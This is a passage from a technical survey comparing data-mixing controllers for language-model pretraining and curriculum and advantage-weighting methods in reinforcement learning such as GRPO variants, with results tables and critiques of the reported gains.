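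A controller can avoid this problem by recalculating the shares from a fixed starting point each time. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the update that does this, using a moving average of the scores instead of their sum. If the average gives equal weight to the newest score and to its previous value, the noise in the example produces a standard deviation of only 0.08, or a factor of 1.09, however long the run. But small real differences can no longer build up either.

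LogFloor, introduced by Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, also starts from a fixed base. Engineers set a floor for each skill, which is the improvement they require. The improvement is the skill's starting loss divided by its current loss, so a value of 3 means the loss has fallen to a third. The deficit d_k is the distance still to go, or zero once the skill reaches its floor. LogFloor then calculates

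share of skill k ∝ q_k · exp(d_k / η)

where q_k is the skill's fixed base share. Here η works the other way round, and a smaller value concentrates training on the largest deficits. If all deficits are equal, the exponential is the same for every skill and cancels out, so the shares return to the base. LogFloor also caps the shares and blends them with the previous round's. A noisy reading can still distort the next round, but its effect fades.

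This fallback works when the deficits are equal, but uninformative deficits can be unequal. If the examples for one skill were mislabelled, the model might never reach that skill's floor. The skill's deficit would stay large while the others closed, and LogFloor would keep giving that skill as much training as the caps allowed.

### Earlier methods compared with uniform sampling

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the main methods on six combinations of text groups from SlimPajama, a public dataset with seven groups. Three combinations had two groups each, two had three groups each, and one had all seven. The models had 160 million parameters and trained for 5,000 steps, or 40,000 with all seven groups. Each method could use up to ten extra full-length runs to choose each group's share of the data.

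The comparison also included grid search, which tries up to ten fixed mixtures and keeps the best, and Data Mixing Laws, which fits a formula to such runs and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The table shows the change in average test perplexity relative to uniform sampling, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Settings improved (of 6) | Best result | Worst result | Extra runs |
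|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 4 | −0.65 | +0.49 | 10 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 4 | −0.64 | +1.64 | 10 |
| Skill-It | 5 | −0.73 | +0.55 | one per group |
| DoReMi | 3 | −0.39 | +6.90 | 2 |
| DoGE | 1 | −0.68 | +1.84 | 1 |
| Aioli | 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 | 0 |

None of the earlier methods consistently beat uniform sampling, and for most of them the largest loss was bigger than the largest gain. Skill-It came closest, with an average gain of 0.24 points, compared with 0.27 for Aioli, the method that Chen, Hu and colleagues propose.

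Grid search improved on uniform sampling in all three two-group settings, where its candidates included an even split. It did worse than uniform sampling in two of the three settings with three or seven groups, where it tried ten random mixtures instead. As with LLMZero, including the default (here, uniform sampling) among the candidates would probably have prevented most of that loss.

DoReMi's worst results came with heavily skewed shares. When the only other group was C4, a collection of web text, it gave GitHub 86 percent of the training data, and perplexity was 5.3 points worse than with uniform sampling. When the other groups were Wikipedia and CommonCrawl, another web collection, GitHub got 71 percent and perplexity was 6.9 points worse. With all seven groups, GitHub still got 47 percent.

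DoReMi's score seems to have been wrong in a consistent direction. Random drift alone would make GitHub the largest group in all three settings only about once in 42 tries, though these shares come from just one random seed per setting.

### Why the scores were wrong

Chen, Hu and colleagues show that the update rules of DoReMi, DoGE and Skill-It all assume the same relationship between shares and losses, which they call a mixing law:

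new loss on group i = old loss on group i − Σ_j A_ij · p_j

A_ij is how much training on group j lowers the loss on group i. Summing A_ij over i gives the total benefit of training on group j, which is the ideal score for the multiplicative update. Each method in effect makes its own estimate of A.

To test the law, they trained models partway, continued training from that point with many different mixtures, and measured the losses. The law fitted well, explaining about 95 percent of the variation in loss on average. They then compared each method's estimate of A with the fitted values. The estimates were often poor, and their closeness to the fitted values accounted for about half of the variation in the methods' gains over uniform sampling. Inaccurate estimates therefore explain much of the methods' poor performance, though not all of it.

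DoReMi's estimate ignores how training on one group of data changes the loss on another. In one test with arXiv papers and StackExchange questions, the calculation that included these effects gave StackExchange a slightly higher total benefit than arXiv, 0.282 against 0.274. Fitting the law without them reversed the order, with 0.284 for arXiv and 0.238 for StackExchange.

Skill-It measures the effects only once, before the final run, but they can change. At step 2,000 of one test, the benefit of GitHub was 0.135 and that of C4 was 0.098. By step 4,000 they were 0.016 and 0.017, so the order had reversed and the two were almost equal. A controller should by then have been sampling almost uniformly, but the multiplicative update would have kept any shift it had built up towards GitHub. This pair was also the only setting where Skill-It did worse than uniform sampling.

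Even with perfect scores, these methods would optimise only for the next round, like the greedy learning-rate controller. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested whether this matters by splitting a run into two halves and trying 81 combinations of mixtures. Choosing the best mixture for each half in turn gave the best final result for two pairs of groups, but not for GitHub and C4. For that pair, the step-by-step choice used 60 percent GitHub and then 40 percent, and ended at a perplexity of 36.5. The best schedule went from 30 to 60 percent and reached 34.7. The comparison used only one seed, but the 1.8-point difference is larger than any gain over uniform sampling in the table.

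### Aioli's gains and their limits

Aioli estimates A during the run it is controlling. It divides training into 20 rounds and sets aside part of each round for short tests, about 13 percent with two groups and 29 percent with three. In each test, the model trains on a mixture tilted towards one group, and Aioli records the change in validation loss on every group. The tests alternate between groups so that no group is tested only in the early or late steps, and Aioli averages the results. It then solves a set of linear equations for A and applies the multiplicative update.

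Aioli's tests are part of normal training, so it needs no extra runs, but it must measure the validation losses repeatedly. The estimates are still noisy. Each test mixture spreads 75 percent of training evenly across the groups and gives the other 25 percent to one group, so the calculation multiplies the measured differences, and any noise in them, by four.

Aioli also rescales A in every round so that later updates are not much smaller than early ones. This could magnify measurement noise when the real differences fade. In the GitHub and C4 test, the main entries of A shrank six- to tenfold between steps 2,000 and 4,000, so rescaling would magnify the noise by a similar amount.

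The average improvement of 0.27 points is less than 1 percent of the perplexity under uniform sampling. At least one other method beat Aioli in four of the six settings. Aioli's consistency may come partly from staying close to uniform sampling. With seven groups, its average shares over the run were all between 14.0 and 14.4 percent, compared with 14.3 percent under uniform sampling. A simpler version that ignored cross-group effects still improved on uniform sampling in every setting, by 0.23 points on average, so those effects seem to matter less for Aioli than the diagnosis of DoReMi suggests.

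Chen, Hu and colleagues chose Aioli's settings separately for each combination of groups, which may overstate its gains. When they varied the settings for arXiv and StackExchange, the gain ranged from 0.003 to 0.28 points, but Aioli never did worse than uniform sampling. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, Aioli improved results on two combinations by 0.28 and 0.40 points, while DoGE made both worse.

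In another experiment, the other methods had to learn their shares from much shorter runs. With all seven groups, the mixture from Data Mixing Laws gave a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for uniform sampling. When Aioli took over early in the run, perplexity fell to 25.7. Most of this improvement probably came from returning to uniform sampling, because Aioli resets the shares to uniform before adjusting them. Uniform sampling alone would have recovered about 11 of the 12 points. Across all methods and settings, adding Aioli helped in 28 of 30 cases.

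Uniform sampling, the default, is much weaker when the target is a kind of text that the training groups don't include. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained models on arXiv, books and GitHub, then tested them on StackExchange. Uniform sampling gave a perplexity of 39.6, and every other method improved on it. DoGE lowered perplexity by 7.6 points and Aioli by 4.0, the smallest improvement.

Lower perplexity also did not lead to better scores on question-answering tests. Data Mixing Laws had the worst perplexity with seven groups but the best average accuracy, 33.3 percent against 30.5 for uniform sampling and 31.1 for Aioli. Almost all of its lead came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, Data Mixing Laws and uniform sampling averaged 29.3 and 29.2 percent. Models this small may be too weak for these tests to be much help in judging which mixture is better.

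### When the controller knows the target

LogFloor instead tries to bring every skill up to its floor using as few training tokens as possible. Training has to continue until even the weakest skill is good enough, whereas an average can hide one weak skill.

Choi and colleagues tested LogFloor with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on five skills from bAbI, a set of simple reading and reasoning exercises. They used six floors from 2.8 to 3.3, with five random seeds for each. LogFloor reached the floors in all 30 runs, and in 28 of them the model also cleared every floor on held-out questions. The table shows the tokens saved relative to uniform sampling.

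| Method | Tokens saved overall | Range across the six floors |
|---|---|---|
| LogFloor | 56.2% | 49.1% to 62.2% |
| LogFloor, concentrating on the largest deficit | 51.1% | 44.9% to 55.7% |
| Online Data Mixing | −0.9% | −19.6% to 20.9% |
| Skill-It | −7.8% | −22.9% to 3.6% |

The overall figures add up the tokens from all runs, so longer runs count for more. If every run counts equally, LogFloor's average saving is 40.5 percent.

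The comparison is uneven because Skill-It and Online Data Mixing were not given the floors. They could keep training a skill that had already passed its floor because its loss was still high. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether LogFloor's update rule is better than theirs, and a fairer test would give the floors to all three. The results do show how much a controller can gain when it measures almost exactly what the engineers want. Online Data Mixing used a signal only loosely related to the objective, and its results ranged from much better than the default to much worse.

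### From small models to large ones

Testing many mixtures on a large model takes too much compute, so engineers often search with small proxy models. RegMix, a widely used method, trains hundreds of small models on different fixed mixtures and fits a formula that predicts the loss from each data source's share of the mixture. The large model then trains on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. This works if the same mixtures are best at both model sizes.

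Choi and colleagues tested this by giving RegMix larger and larger search budgets on a model with 70 million parameters, then using the chosen mixtures to train a model with 12 billion. More searching kept improving the small model's results, but the large model's did not improve steadily. One likely reason is that a longer search finds mixtures that suit the small model's peculiarities, or that look good by chance.

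Other studies found that mixture rankings from small models carry over fairly well to larger ones. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) used results from 512 mixtures on models with one million parameters and recovered most of the ranking at one billion, although it compared only 64 mixtures at that size. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), from work for the Olmo 3 language models, found a rank correlation of 0.73 between models with one million and one billion parameters, and about 0.89 or higher when the small models had at least 15 million.

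A good overall ranking helps engineers avoid bad mixtures, but it may not identify the best of the top few. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model worked well for a 16-billion-parameter one, but that is a much smaller increase in size than from 70 million to 12 billion.

The best mixture can also change with scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models did best with more factual text and less maths and code. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) used small runs to predict how the best mixture would shift. At the larger scale, the adjusted mixture beat the one that was best for the small model.

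Repetition explains some of these shifts. Suppose a collection of 100 million high-quality tokens gets half of a training run. A run of one billion tokens goes through the collection five times, but a run of 16 billion goes through it 80 times, and by the end the model has little left to learn from it. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested this with a mixture of Wikipedia articles and web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, an experiment one-sixteenth as long as the full run gave a web share that was wrong by 85 percentage points. When they shrank the collections by the same factor as the run, which kept the number of repetitions the same, the error fell to 10 points.

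Matching repetition did not always help, and with the smallest model (30 million parameters) it raised the error from 25 to 55 points. Running two short experiments of different lengths and extrapolating the trend also brought the error for the largest model down to 9 points, but used 19 percent of the full run's tokens instead of about 6 percent.

The learning rate of a small run can also change which data look better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that slightly increasing it on a 125-million-parameter model reversed which of two versions of a dataset looked better. They recommend training small proxy models with a tiny learning rate, so that the result depends mainly on whether the data move the model in a useful direction, and less on how the model responds to large steps. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation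 between the proxy models' results and those of a carefully tuned one-billion-parameter model to above 0.95.

Another way to reduce errors is to use measurements from the large model. *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends RegMix to change the mixture five times during training. Its offline version plans every change in advance from the small models' loss curves. Each prediction depends on the one before, so errors can build up. The online version replaces the predicted loss with the large model's actual loss at each change. With 512 small models, average scores on 13 tests were 47.41 for RegMix, 48.09 for the offline version and 48.44 for the online version.

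The evidence is weak for Zhao, Miao and colleagues' claim that the online version's advantage comes from the real measurements. Because larger models have lower losses, the program first multiplies the large model's loss by a correction factor. Changing this factor from about 1.07 to 2.0 moved the average score by at most 0.25, which is close to the online version's whole advantage. If such different corrected losses lead to nearly the same score, the actual loss may have little influence on the mixture.

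LogFloor can also reuse a small model's results after a short check on the large model. Choi and colleagues recorded the sequence of shares that LogFloor chose for a 70-million-parameter model. They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model with uniform sampling for three rounds, used its scores to find the matching stage of the small model's run, and followed the recorded sequence from there. The large model reached its floors in all eight runs and used 37.6 percent fewer tokens than uniform sampling, with the small run included in the total. With only eight runs, this estimate is very uncertain. If each run counts equally and the small run is excluded, the average reduction was 30.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.6 to 50.9 percent.

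Chen, Murray and colleagues use a simpler protection in Olmix, which pulls the chosen mixture towards the default. Like RegMix, Olmix predicts the loss for any mixture p from small models, but it minimises

predicted loss + λ · KL(p‖p₀)

where p₀ is proportional sampling and KL is the KL divergence between the two mixtures. If the predictions hardly differ between mixtures, the second term dominates and the result stays close to p₀. With λ = 0, the program found the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, but a one-billion-parameter model did better with λ = 0.05, the stronger of the two pulls they tested. The pull improved the final model even though it made the predicted loss worse.

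## Reinforcement learning when rewards barely distinguish answers or tasks

In reinforcement learning, a controller can choose which tasks the policy practises and how many rollouts each one gets. Many tasks have a pass-fail reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy always passes or always fails a task, every answer gets the same reward, so training has no basis for favouring one answer over another. The usual default is to sample tasks at random and give each the same number of rollouts.

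### The variance of a pass-fail reward

If the policy solves a task with probability p, the average reward is p and the variance of the reward is

p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · (0 − p)² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when p is 0 or 1.

In a simple case, the same quantity is the gradient that training follows. If a single parameter θ sets the success rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The gradient is therefore largest for a task the policy solves half the time and approaches zero as the success rate nears 0 or 1.

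A finite sample makes the problem worse when a task's success rate p is near 0 or 1. The chance that all eight rollouts get the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1 percent at p = 0.5, but 43 percent at p = 0.9 and 92 percent at p = 0.99.

A curriculum is a rule for choosing tasks as training goes on. It can estimate the success rate p from a few attempts at each task, then choose the tasks with the highest p(1 − p) for training.

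### Estimated regret compared with success rate

Many curricula for simulated environments instead look for tasks with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return. Calculating regret exactly would require the best policy for every task, so these curricula estimate it. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the two most common estimates. Both rely on a value function, a learned prediction of future reward.

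- Positive value loss (PVL) averages how much better an attempt went than the value function predicted, counting any shortfall as zero.
- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return so far on a task and subtracts the value function's prediction, averaged over the attempt.

The main test used a simulated robot that navigates randomly generated mazes, or levels, using a laser range finder. Rutherford and colleagues gathered 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates. MaxMC didn't correlate with p(1 − p) and correlated only slightly with the success rate itself. PVL correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but it was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, because it can't predict the return well when the robot sees only part of a maze.

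Two well-known curricula use these estimates. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) keeps the random levels with the highest scores and trains on them again, and ACCEL also makes small changes to those levels. The table shows the levels they had selected, averaged over training. The last two rows come from Sampling For Learnability (SFL), which Rutherford and colleagues propose as an alternative. SFL tries thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p).

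| Levels | Average p(1 − p) | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with PVL | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| All random levels tried by SFL | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Levels selected by SFL | 0.22 | 0.59 |

By this measure, the regret estimates picked levels hardly more useful than random ones, and mostly levels that the policy could already solve.

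Random sampling was therefore a strong default. With four robots sharing a maze, no regret-based method outperformed it, while SFL beat them all. With one robot, every method had a similar average success rate on 10,000 random solvable mazes, but SFL did better on the mazes where each method was weakest. The same was true on Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes.

In the one-robot test, Rutherford and colleagues also ranked levels by 1 − p, using only mazes they knew to be solvable. This score is close to true regret and did about as well as SFL, so regret itself was not the problem. Without the restriction it did badly, because an impossible maze has p = 0 and gets the top score. SFL doesn't need the restriction because its score, p(1 − p), is zero for impossible mazes.

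Much of SFL's benefit seems to come from leaving out levels the agent always or never solves. A version that gave the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 still beat the regret-based methods, though by less than SFL did. Moving the peak of the score from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better, but moving it to 0.99 worked badly.

SFL's extra attempts take time. A one-robot run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for random sampling, and SFL made fewer updates to compensate. With four robots, SFL and ACCEL made equal numbers of updates, but an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run 18, so SFL had over a third more computing time in one of its clearest wins. These simulators can run thousands of attempts at once, but language models write long answers slowly, so estimating p for thousands of questions takes much more computing time.

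*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that PVL and MaxMC also miss the hardest levels. PVL is high where the policy does better than expected, but on hard levels the policy usually does worse. MaxMC needs at least one attempt with a high return, which is unlikely there.

An alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), finds the point in an attempt where the value estimate was highest and measures how far the policy then fell short of it. Suppose the value function gives 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.8 near the goal, but the agent turns away and earns nothing. If the 0.8 is right and moves have predictable results, a better policy could have earned at least 0.8, so the regret at the start is at least 0.5. MNA averages gaps of this kind over shorter and longer stretches of the attempt.

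In Mead and colleagues' experiments, MNA outperformed the older estimates. Combined with a generator that builds each level as the agent explores it, MNA also beat existing methods, especially in large environments. But an over-optimistic value function can give impossible levels a high score. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the policy has never solved. This also excludes learnable levels the policy hasn't solved yet, which may include some of the hard levels MNA was designed to find.

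### How GRPO scales rewards

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models, treats the answers to one question as a group and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (spread of the group + δ)

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the earlier example of two right answers out of eight, the spread is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

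For pass-fail rewards, with n₊ right answers and n₋ wrong ones, the formula reduces to

right answer: √(n₋ / n₊)

wrong answer: −√(n₊ / n₋)

When advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, their average size is 2√(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the share of right answers. Without the division, it would be 2p̂(1 − p̂). The division therefore gives more relative weight to questions with very few or very many right answers. For example, it raises the weight of a group with one right answer in 16 from 23 percent to 48 percent of the weight of an evenly split group.

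When all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't move the policy, though a KL penalty still may. Skipping the reward update is a sensible fallback when the group contains no evidence about which answer is better.

The fallback is also abrupt. If two answers score 0.500 and 0.501, the mean is 0.5005 and the spread is 0.0005, so the advantages are about −1 and +1, the same as for rewards of 0 and 1. A difference of 0.001 may be pure noise, yet it takes the update from zero to full strength, much like the jump in the price threshold described earlier. This problem can arise with graded scores, such as those from a learned reward model, but not with pass-fail rewards, which are never almost equal. Dividing by the spread puts every group on the same scale, so random scores produce updates as large as reliable scores do.

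A larger δ would make the fallback gradual. With δ = 0.05, the advantages for scores of 0.500 and 0.501 shrink to about 0.01 in size, while those for 0 and 1 stay at 0.91. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, leaves out the division, so the advantages for 0.500 and 0.501 are 0.0005 in size. Either change also weakens the update when a small difference in score is real.

### Lucky guesses

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that GRPO's advantage formula gives a correct guess the same weight as correct reasoning. On a question with four choices, guessing alone would get four out of 16 answers right on average. A single right answer out of 16 is below that average, so it is weak evidence of reasoning, yet its advantage is √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for a right answer in an evenly split group.

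Suppose the policy reasons its way to the right answer on 10 percent of four-choice questions and guesses at random on the rest. Guessing then gives correct answers on another 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5 percent of questions, so only about three in ten correct answers come from reasoning. A curriculum that scores questions by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate, can similarly favor questions that the policy only guesses on. Such a question has p = 0.25 and a score of 0.19, three quarters of the maximum.

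Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO teaches the policy to guess. Some individual updates do, but the average effect is less clear. If reasoning succeeds more often than guessing, guessed answers earn less on average than the group's mean reward, so GRPO discourages them on balance. Lucky guesses seem to act mainly as noise, which the weight of 3.87 amplifies.

Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every right answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer −n₊/n₋. The two sides still cancel out, but a rare success no longer gets a large weight:

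| Right answers out of 16 | GRPO: right, wrong | SignBalance: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87, −0.26 | 1, −0.07 |
| 4 | 1.73, −0.58 | 1, −0.33 |
| 8 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 15 | 0.26, −3.87 | 1, −15 |

Only the weights for right answers are independent of the mix of right and wrong answers, although Wang and colleagues describe all of these weights that way. A single wrong answer among 15 right ones gets a weight of −15, about four times its weight under GRPO.

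In every row, the SignBalance values are the GRPO values multiplied by √(n₊/n₋). Before clipping, the two methods therefore push the policy in the same direction on any one question. Compared with GRPO, SignBalance gives less weight to questions the policy usually fails and more to those it usually passes. It does not distinguish guesses from reasoned answers within a group.

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on eight benchmarks. They compared SignBalance with GRPO and with DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO that discards groups of answers with equal rewards.

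| Benchmark | GRPO (%) | DAPO (%) | SignBalance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open answers* | | | |
| GSM8K | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| MATH-500 | 56.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Minerva | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.1 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| *Few possible answers* | | | |
| MMLU maths | 52.9 | 55.9 | 54.1 |
| SAT maths | 65.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| AQuA | 29.5 | 36.2 | 35.4 |
| AMC | 6.0 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| *Average of all eight* | 34.2 | 36.3 | 36.6 |

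SignBalance had the best average, but it scored below both GRPO and DAPO on MATH-500, below GRPO on GSM8K, and below DAPO on MMLU maths and AQuA. With a 3-billion-parameter model and harder tests, it averaged 43.8 percent, against 42.8 for GRPO and 42.6 for DAPO, though DAPO again scored higher on MATH-500.

Some of the gaps amount to only a few questions. The SAT scores are consistent with a 64-question test and the AMC scores with an 83-question test, so SignBalance leads GRPO by four questions on each. Wang and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same average they report, which tends to inflate scores, though SignBalance led GRPO throughout training.

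The explanation is less convincing than the scores. The training problems came from MATH, which asks for open answers. Many of these are small whole numbers, but Wang and colleagues estimate that a random guess of the right type would be correct only about 1.5 percent of the time across the whole set. Lucky guesses on four-choice questions therefore can't account for the gains. DAPO, which keeps GRPO's weights for rare successes, also gained nearly as much on the tests with few possible answers.

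Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a text collection, a task in which many searches can lead to the right answer by chance. SignBalance averaged 37.8 percent on six tests, compared with 36.4 percent for StepSearch, the best competing method. StepSearch scored higher on MuSiQue, which requires several linked searches, with 19.5 percent to SignBalance's 17.5 percent.

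### Skipping groups with equal rewards

Groups of answers with equal rewards are common. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35 percent of questions in its GRPO runs gave no reward signal. DAPO skips such groups and samples more questions to fill the batch, but the skipped answers take as much compute to generate as any others. If a share q of groups has equal rewards, DAPO needs 1/(1 − q) times as many questions, or about 1.5 times as many at 35 percent and five times at 80 percent.

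A method called GRESO tries to avoid this waste by using rewards from earlier in training to predict which questions to skip. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) found that GRESO needed about twice as many rollouts as GRPO for the same number of updates. With equal numbers of rollouts, GRESO had a lower average score than GRPO on three of four models. The extra rollouts needed to find better questions can cancel the benefit of avoiding useless updates.

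### Spending more rollouts where they may help

More attempts can make a group useful when all the attempts so far have failed. If the policy solves a question 5 percent of the time, it has a 66 percent chance of failing all of its first eight attempts and a 44 percent chance of failing all of 16. AERO, Zhang and colleagues' method, starts with eight attempts per question. It then gives each question with no successes two more attempts at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out.

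AERO then discards many of the wrong answers, keeping one for each right answer when successes are rare. A question that the policy solves one time in 20 may therefore enter the update with one right and one wrong answer. GRPO's formula assigns them advantages of +1 and −1, as if the policy solved the question half the time. The rare success doesn't get the extra-large weight it would get in plain GRPO, but the advantages no longer reflect how rare it was.

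For groups whose rewards remain equal, AERO replaces the observed success rate with

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

When all eight answers to a problem fail, AERO estimates the success rate at 0.1 instead of zero, so each failure falls slightly below the estimate. AERO then keeps a few of the answers at random, typically four, and the update makes them all less likely, with no evidence about which was closest to being right. In a test of this step alone, average accuracy on maths problems rose only from 31.8 to 32.2 percent.

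AERO cut the time per training step from 34.3 to 19.1 minutes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 21.5 to 10.8 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model. The savings came from updating on an average of 4.6 answers per question instead of 16, since generating answers took as much computation as under GRPO. For the smaller model, accuracy on maths was 34.5 percent against 34.0, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.28). For the larger model, it was 48.0 percent against 46.9 (p = 0.05). The gain was clearer on programming problems, where AERO scored 26.4 percent, DAPO 25.2 and GRPO 23.8.

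Jiang and colleagues' VIGOR gives extra rollouts to questions with mixed results. It starts with two rollouts per question, then keeps the half of the questions with the highest reward variance and gives each four more. It repeats this step twice, doubling the number of new rollouts per question each time. Half of the questions end with two rollouts and an eighth end with 30, but the average is eight, the same as in the GRPO runs.

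The choice rests on a proof that the reward-driven gradient from a question can be no larger than a constant times the spread of its rewards. A large spread therefore allows a large gradient but does not guarantee a useful one. Two rollouts also give only a very rough estimate of the spread. If the policy solves a question 5 percent of the time, two rollouts yield one right and one wrong answer less than 10 percent of the time, so VIGOR will usually measure no variance in the questions that AERO is mainly meant to rescue.

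Even so, VIGOR beat both random selection and selection by difficulty in a direct comparison. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO needed 2.3 times as many rollouts as VIGOR to reach a target accuracy in maths. Final scores differed much less, with VIGOR's average across six maths tests between 0.5 and 1.3 points higher than GRPO's on the four models. VIGOR also solved 45.7 percent of programming problems, compared with 44.0 percent for GRPO.

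About 20 percent of the samples in VIGOR's updates still carried no signal. Jiang and colleagues tried other schedules, including one that adapted to the share of wasted rollouts, but none beat the original by the end. Reducing waste is evidently not enough, and the method also has to find questions the policy can learn a lot from.

### Borrowing a baseline from similar questions

Another response generates no extra answers and compares a group with past results. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, sort questions into clusters of similar meaning and keep a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. They then replace the mean and spread in GRPO's formula with

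baseline = w · cluster mean + (1 − w) · group mean

spread² = w · cluster variance + (1 − w) · group variance

The weight w depends on how precisely the cluster's mean is known:

w = exp(−(σ / √N) / T)

Here σ is the cluster's standard deviation, N is roughly the number of rewards used to estimate it, and T sets how quickly trust falls as uncertainty grows.

Suppose a cluster has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.21, and w is 0.8. If every answer in a new group is wrong, the baseline is 0.24 and the spread is 0.41, so each answer has an advantage of −0.59. If every answer is right, each has an advantage of 1.37. GRPO would give each answer an advantage of zero in both cases.

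Chang and colleagues tested different weights on a 7-billion-parameter maths model:

| Weight on past results | Average of six maths scores (%) |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 45.5 |
| Fixed at one half | 43.7 |
| Based only on σ | 49.1 |
| Based only on N | 49.7 |
| Based on both (BV-Blend) | 51.7 |

Giving past results a fixed weight did worse than ignoring them, while weighting them by reliability did much better, so the benefit of using them depends on the rule for when to trust them.

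The weight measures only how precisely the cluster's mean is known, and that mean may be a poor guide to a particular question. Suppose half the questions in a cluster are easy and the other half are impossible because their answer keys are wrong. The cluster's mean of about 0.5 could look reliable and get a high weight. BV-Blend would then penalize every answer to the impossible questions each time they came up, a misleading signal that GRPO would avoid by ignoring those questions.

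The past results may also be very recent, because the update as printed takes 90 percent of a cluster's new mean from the latest batch with questions from that cluster. Each batch has only 16 questions, so one or two of them may dominate a cluster's history. BV-Blend also needs a separate model to compare the meanings of questions, and Chang and colleagues warn that the method may perform worse if the questions change substantially during training.

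If the rewards in a cluster have always been zero, their standard deviation is zero and w rises to 1. The baseline, the spread and every advantage are then zero too. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may help little when past results don't vary either.

### Tasks the policy never solves

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies this extreme case. The task is to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. In the hard version, ten branches, each ten points long, lead out from the centre. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model never found the right path, so every reward was zero.

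They tried four training methods, and all of them stayed at zero:

- Dr. GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from.
- VinePPO scores each step of an answer by how much it changes the success rate of new rollouts from that point. Those rollouts all failed too, so every step scored zero.
- Progress Rewards scores steps in a similar way but can use a different, stronger model for the new rollouts.
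- Best-of-N training rewards the model for getting at least one of several answers right, in the hope of more varied attempts. It produced very large updates against wrong answers, and unless a strong KL penalty held it back, the model began repeating characters.

Replacing a missing signal with a proxy can fail, as Prakash and Buvanesh found with Progress Rewards. They used two stronger models, which solved the hard task about 65 and 85 percent of the time and gave non-zero scores to about half or more of the steps. The policy still learned nothing useful, and its answers often broke down into repeated words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models were a poor match for the policy being trained.

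All four methods worked on a smaller network with three branches of three points, where the model's initial success rate was about 20 percent. They failed on the hard task because they needed at least an occasional success to learn from.

Adding easier tasks solved the problem without any change to the training method. When half of the examples had five branches of five points, Dr. GRPO also learned the hard task. Very easy examples did not help. When the easy examples had only two branches, the model learned to check two and stop. When their branches had only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases it mastered the easy examples but still failed the hard ones.

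Scoring tasks by p(1 − p) would not have identified the right examples, because the score shows whether the policy has room to improve on a task, not whether the improvement will carry over to a harder one. Prakash and Buvanesh found that an equal mixture of all four kinds of network also worked, so the right difficulty did not have to be chosen in advance. This is again the default of uniform sampling, and it uses some rollouts on examples that turn out to be too easy or too hard. The experiments used one small model and one type of puzzle, and they depended on having tasks of intermediate difficulty, between trivial and impossible.

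## Using a model's own confidence as its reward

The methods in the last section need an answer key to decide which rollouts are right. Without one, a controller can reward the model for being sure of its answers, hoping that confident answers are more often correct. The model's confidence is then a proxy for the target, its accuracy. This avoids the cost of labels, but training changes the same model that supplies the proxy.

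### Two kinds of confidence reward

A certainty reward uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. For an answer of n tokens, one version is

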